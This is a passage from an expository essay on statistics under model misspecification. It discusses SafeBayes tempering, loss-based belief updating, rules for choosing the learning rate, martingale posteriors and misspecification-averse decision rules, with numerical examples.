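where the noise had a variance of 1/20. On heads, they set Y and all the variables to zero. They call these points easy, because the correct regression passes exactly through them.

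The analysis averaged over 51 linear models. The smallest used none of the variables, the next used X₁, and so on up to all 50, with a prior that favoured the smaller models. Every model assumed that the noise had the same variance at every point, which was the only false assumption. The model with four variables contained the correct coefficients. Of all the distributions in the models, the closest to the truth had these coefficients and a noise variance of 1/40, the average over easy and noisy points. It also gave the smallest squared prediction error.

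The standard posterior did not find them. As the sample grew, it shifted to models with more and more variables. Up to about 100 points, its squared error was roughly three times the best achievable, whereas always predicting zero would have given an error only 1.8 times the best. The posterior was also overconfident, since its predictions were much less accurate than it implied. It recovered only at very large samples, and later still when Grünwald and van Ommen used 100 variables instead of 50. When they generated data without easy points, so that the model was correct, the standard posterior did very well with either number of variables.

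Part of the reason is that the variance at the noisy points is twice what the best model assumes, so a useless variable has more scatter to fit. In large samples, adding such a variable raises the maximised log-likelihood by 1 on average, compared with 1/2 when the model is right. A learning rate of one half would cancel the extra gain.

Grünwald and van Ommen choose the rate from the data with a method called SafeBayes. It tries a range of rates from 1 down to 1/256. For each rate, it goes through the data in order, forms the tempered posterior from the earlier points, and measures that posterior's loss in predicting the next point. It picks the rate with the smallest total loss.

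Ordinary Bayesian scoring averages the candidates' predictions and takes minus the logarithm of the result, whereas SafeBayes scores each candidate separately and averages the scores. If a coin is fair and the posterior is split evenly between heads probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, the averaged prediction is exactly right at 0.5, and its loss is 0.693 per toss. The separate losses average 0.714. This difference matters because ordinary scoring can give a good score to a blend of bad models, while SafeBayes favours learning rates at which the individual candidates predict well.

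In the regression, SafeBayes consistently chose learning rates below 1, and about 0.4 in a simpler version with 100 points. It soon settled on four variables. It needed about twice as many points to reach a given accuracy as it did when the model was correct, which is as good as one could hope when half the points carry almost no information. When the model was correct, it did slightly worse than the standard posterior in this comparison.

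Grünwald and van Ommen also tried the natural Bayesian method of choosing the η that made the data most probable. This gave values too close to 1 and did not repair the predictions. They comment that η exists for cases where the model's assumptions fail, so one can't expect to learn its value from those assumptions. This is a clear concession to the critics of coherent Bayesianism, because an analyst who expresses doubt about the model as a value of η has to set that value by some means other than conditioning.

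The experiment doesn't show how often this happens. Grünwald and van Ommen describe their data as "evilly chosen" and leave real data for further study. Their results suggest, but don't prove, that the posterior would never recover with infinitely many variables. An earlier proof by Grünwald and Langford covers only a more artificial classification problem. Anyone who plotted the data would see half the points in one place, and Box would then have changed the model. But the same problems appeared on a smaller scale when the easy points were near zero rather than exactly at zero, and those points would have been harder to spot in a plot.

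### Updating from a loss

Tempering still needs a sampling model. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, do without one. The analyst decides what they want to know, such as the median of a population, and chooses a loss that this quantity minimises on average. For the median, the loss is the absolute distance |θ − x|. The update is

posterior ∝ prior × exp[−η × total loss of θ on the data].

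If the loss is −log p(y|θ), this is tempered updating, and with η = 1 it is Bayes' theorem.

Bissiri and colleagues derive the rule by treating the choice of a posterior as a decision. They choose the posterior that minimises the sum of the expected loss under the posterior and a measure of its distance from the prior. They also require that updating on one batch of data and then another gives the same result as updating on both together, and they prove that the distance must then be the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This leads to the formula above.

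The gain is clearest for the faulty instrument, whose 1% of false readings pulled the normal model's estimate from 0 to 1. With the absolute loss, the posterior concentrates around the median, 0.013, much closer to what the instrument usually shows. The prior also makes sense to someone who doesn't believe any model, because it is an opinion about the median of a very long run of readings. This partly answers Vassend's question of what such a prior could be a belief about.

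However, Bissiri and colleagues' coherence requirement concerns batches of data and does not ensure that the posterior is a reasonable belief. In the example of the coin with two allowed rates, the loss −log p(y|θ) with learning rate η = 1 gives the same enormous odds as before, even though the posterior is supposed to express beliefs about which rate is closer to the coin's long-run proportion of heads. Suppose the result is one standard deviation above one half. A uniform prior on the proportion then gives a probability of 0.84 that the higher rate is closer. To match this, the analyst would need a learning rate of about 0.41 for 100 tosses, 0.041 for 10,000 and 0.004 for a million, and a learning rate that depends on the sample size in this way violates the coherence requirement.

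The loss also has no natural scale. If the laboratory records its readings in millimetres instead of centimetres, every absolute loss is ten times as large. With the same η and a flat prior, the posterior for the same median becomes about a third as wide. A likelihood does not have this problem, because its probabilities must add up to 1. Bissiri and colleagues suggest several ways to set η, including matching the width of a frequentist interval or asking how many observations the prior is worth, but do not recommend one over the others.

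### No agreed learning rate

Statisticians have proposed many more rules since then. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) observes that these rules serve different goals, and *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) adds another rule.

Different rules can give very different values of η. In *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026) compared five rules on simulated regressions that left out a relevant variable, with samples of up to 5,000. SafeBayes and ordinary cross-validation with squared errors kept η roughly constant. A Bayesian form of cross-validation, which scores the probability given to each left-out observation, shrank η towards zero at a rate of about 1/n. If a gardener set η to 10/n, any number of seeds would count as ten, and the posterior would never narrow.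 The rule probably does this because the omitted variable doubles the real scatter around the regression, and a permanently wide posterior makes up for the scatter missing from the model. This improves predictions, but the posterior then poorly represents what can be learned from the data about the coefficients.

One could also choose the η at which the fitted model passes a posterior predictive check. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that this method fails for one such check in the standard regression model with normal errors. If the noise variance is known, the check gives the same p-value for every η. If the variance is unknown and has a conventional vague prior, the p-value does not depend on the data, so neither does the choice of η.

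*Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) changes the goal instead. With a fixed η, tempered and loss-based posteriors usually still concentrate on one member of a false family. The proposed posteriors converge on whatever average of members predicts best, much as stacking does. For the coin, they put half the weight on 0.4 and half on 0.6, however many times it is tossed. This is a sensible forecast of a fair coin, but the weights are no longer beliefs about which rate is right or closest.

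### Starting from predictions

De Finetti wanted probabilities only for things people could observe. Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, take this as a method of calculation. An analyst who had seen every observation would know the quantity of interest exactly, so uncertainty about it comes from the observations still missing. They therefore ask for a rule that predicts the next observation from those so far, and proceed as follows:

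1. Draw the next observation from the prediction.
2. Add it to the data, and update the prediction.
3. Continue for thousands of observations, then calculate the quantity of interest from the completed data.
4. Start again from the real data many times. The spread of the answers is the posterior.

If the predictions come from a prior and a sampling model, simulating future data from them gives the same posterior as Bayes' theorem, a result the mathematician Joseph Doob proved in 1949. After three successes in ten, the gardener with the Beta(4,16) prior gives the next seed a 7/30 probability of success. Across repeated simulations of thousands of further seeds, the long-run success rates follow a Beta(7,23) distribution, which is the usual posterior.

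But the predictions can come from any rule. The simplest is to draw at random from the observations so far, including the simulated ones. With three successes in ten, this gives a Beta(3,7) distribution without any prior. For the laboratory with the wrong variance, it gives the mean a standard deviation close to the correct 2/√n, because the width comes from the actual scatter of the measurements. The rule needs no learning rate. However, it gives zero probability to anything that hasn't happened yet, so after ten failures it gives zero probability to any seed ever germinating.

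Fong and colleagues say they give up exchangeability and the usual coherence of belief updating. They give up less than this suggests in terms of betting, because the predictions multiply into one joint distribution for all future observations, and bets at the prices it implies cannot guarantee a loss. But the prediction rule need not follow from any opinion the analyst held before seeing the real data.

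Fong and colleagues replace exchangeability with the requirement that, given the data so far, every future observation has the same distribution. The predictions then form a martingale, meaning that the current prediction equals the expected value of the next one. This requirement is weaker than exchangeability but still excludes the machine that prints alternating 0s and 1s. Someone who has noticed the pattern expects a 0 next and a 1 after that, so the two future results have different distributions. The prediction rule, which the analyst now has to choose, can therefore have the wrong structure, just as a sampling model can. Fong and colleagues consider choosing this rule no more subjective than choosing a likelihood, and they call misspecification in their framework an open question.

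Polson and Zantedeschi (2026) show in *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence* that the martingale condition does not by itself determine the joint probability of several results. For example, four components that each have a failure probability of 0.1 will all fail with probability 0.0001 if the failure rate is known to be 0.1, but with probability 0.00065 if the rate is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.19. The objection applies to someone who states only a current estimate and requires it to be a martingale. Fong and colleagues specify a full sequence of predictions, which does determine the joint probabilities. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) similarly distinguishes predictions that all follow from one prior from predictions that are only self-consistent.

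*TabMGP* (2025) takes its predictions from TabPFN, a machine-learning model trained in advance on tables of data. The paper calls the name "martingale posterior" a misnomer, because rules that violate the martingale condition may still give a valid posterior. If so, even this replacement for exchangeability is optional, and an analyst must judge a prediction rule mainly by how well it predicts.

### Caution in the decision

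One can also leave the model's probabilities alone and act more cautiously on them. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed a rule of this kind for someone with one model. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, extend it to a set of models Q, none of which the person expects to be right, and derive it from axioms about preferences. The value of an action f is

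V(f) = min over p of { E_p[u(f)] + λ × min over q in Q of R(p‖q) }.

Here u(f) is the utility of the outcome, E_p is the expectation under a distribution p, and R(p‖q) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of p from a model q. The person considers every distribution p, including those that no model on the list describes, and looks for the one that makes the action look worst. The second term is a penalty that grows with the distance of p from the nearest model. A large λ makes distant distributions irrelevant, and a small λ expresses a strong fear that the models are wrong. The formula simplifies to

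V(f) = min over q in Q of −λ log E_q[exp(−u(f)/λ)].

Take the person whose posterior is almost entirely on a rate of 0.6 although the coin is fair. They can buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 on heads, and their utility equals their money in dollars.

| λ | Highest price to buy | Lowest price to sell |
|---|---|---|
| No fear of misspecification (infinite λ) | $0.60 | $0.60 |
| 10 | $0.59 | $0.61 |
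| 1 | $0.48 | $0.71 |
| 0.5 | $0.37 | $0.79 |

With λ = 1, this person no longer pays 60 cents for a ticket worth 50. Like Smith's bettors, they decline to trade over a range of prices, but here the range comes from one probability and a fear of error rather than from a vague opinion.

If the person keeps both 0.4 and 0.6 in Q, the range for λ = 1 widens to between 29 and 71 cents. The rule evaluates each action under whichever of the two models is worse for it and ignores their posterior probabilities, even at odds of 58 to 1.

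These preferences violate the independence axiom, one of the standard conditions for maximising expected utility. With λ = 1, the person pays at most 48 cents for the ticket on the coin but up to 60 cents for a ticket in a lottery with a known 60% chance of winning. Many people show a similar preference for known chances in Ellsberg's problem. Among bets on the coin alone, however, someone with a single model ranks actions exactly as a more risk-averse person who trusts that model completely, so an observer could not tell from these bets whether the person dislikes risk or doubts the model. This is because the simplified formula ranks actions in the same order as the expected value of −exp(−u/λ), which is an ordinary utility.

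The new arbitrary choice is λ, whose effect depends on the stakes. With λ = 1, the same person would pay at most 92 cents for a ticket that pays $100 on heads. Watson and Holmes (2014), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, instead examine how an action performs under all distributions within a fixed divergence of the model. If the model puts the rate of heads at 0.6, a divergence of about 0.02 is just enough to include a fair coin, but to choose that divergence the analyst would have to know that a fair coin was worth including. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) uses separate settings for uncertainty about which model is right, the person's attitude to that uncertainty, and their fear that all the models are wrong. It finds that two rules that behave similarly in very large samples can recommend substantially different decisions in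 smaller ones.

Rules of this kind represent doubt about the model explicitly, but outside the probabilities, so anyone who adopts one accepts the critics' point that the posterior does not contain that doubt. The rules also don't specify how the doubt should respond to evidence. If the coin did land heads 600,000 times in a million tosses, the person with λ = 1 would still refuse to pay more than 48 cents for the ticket until they decided to raise λ, and the rule gives them no basis for that decision.
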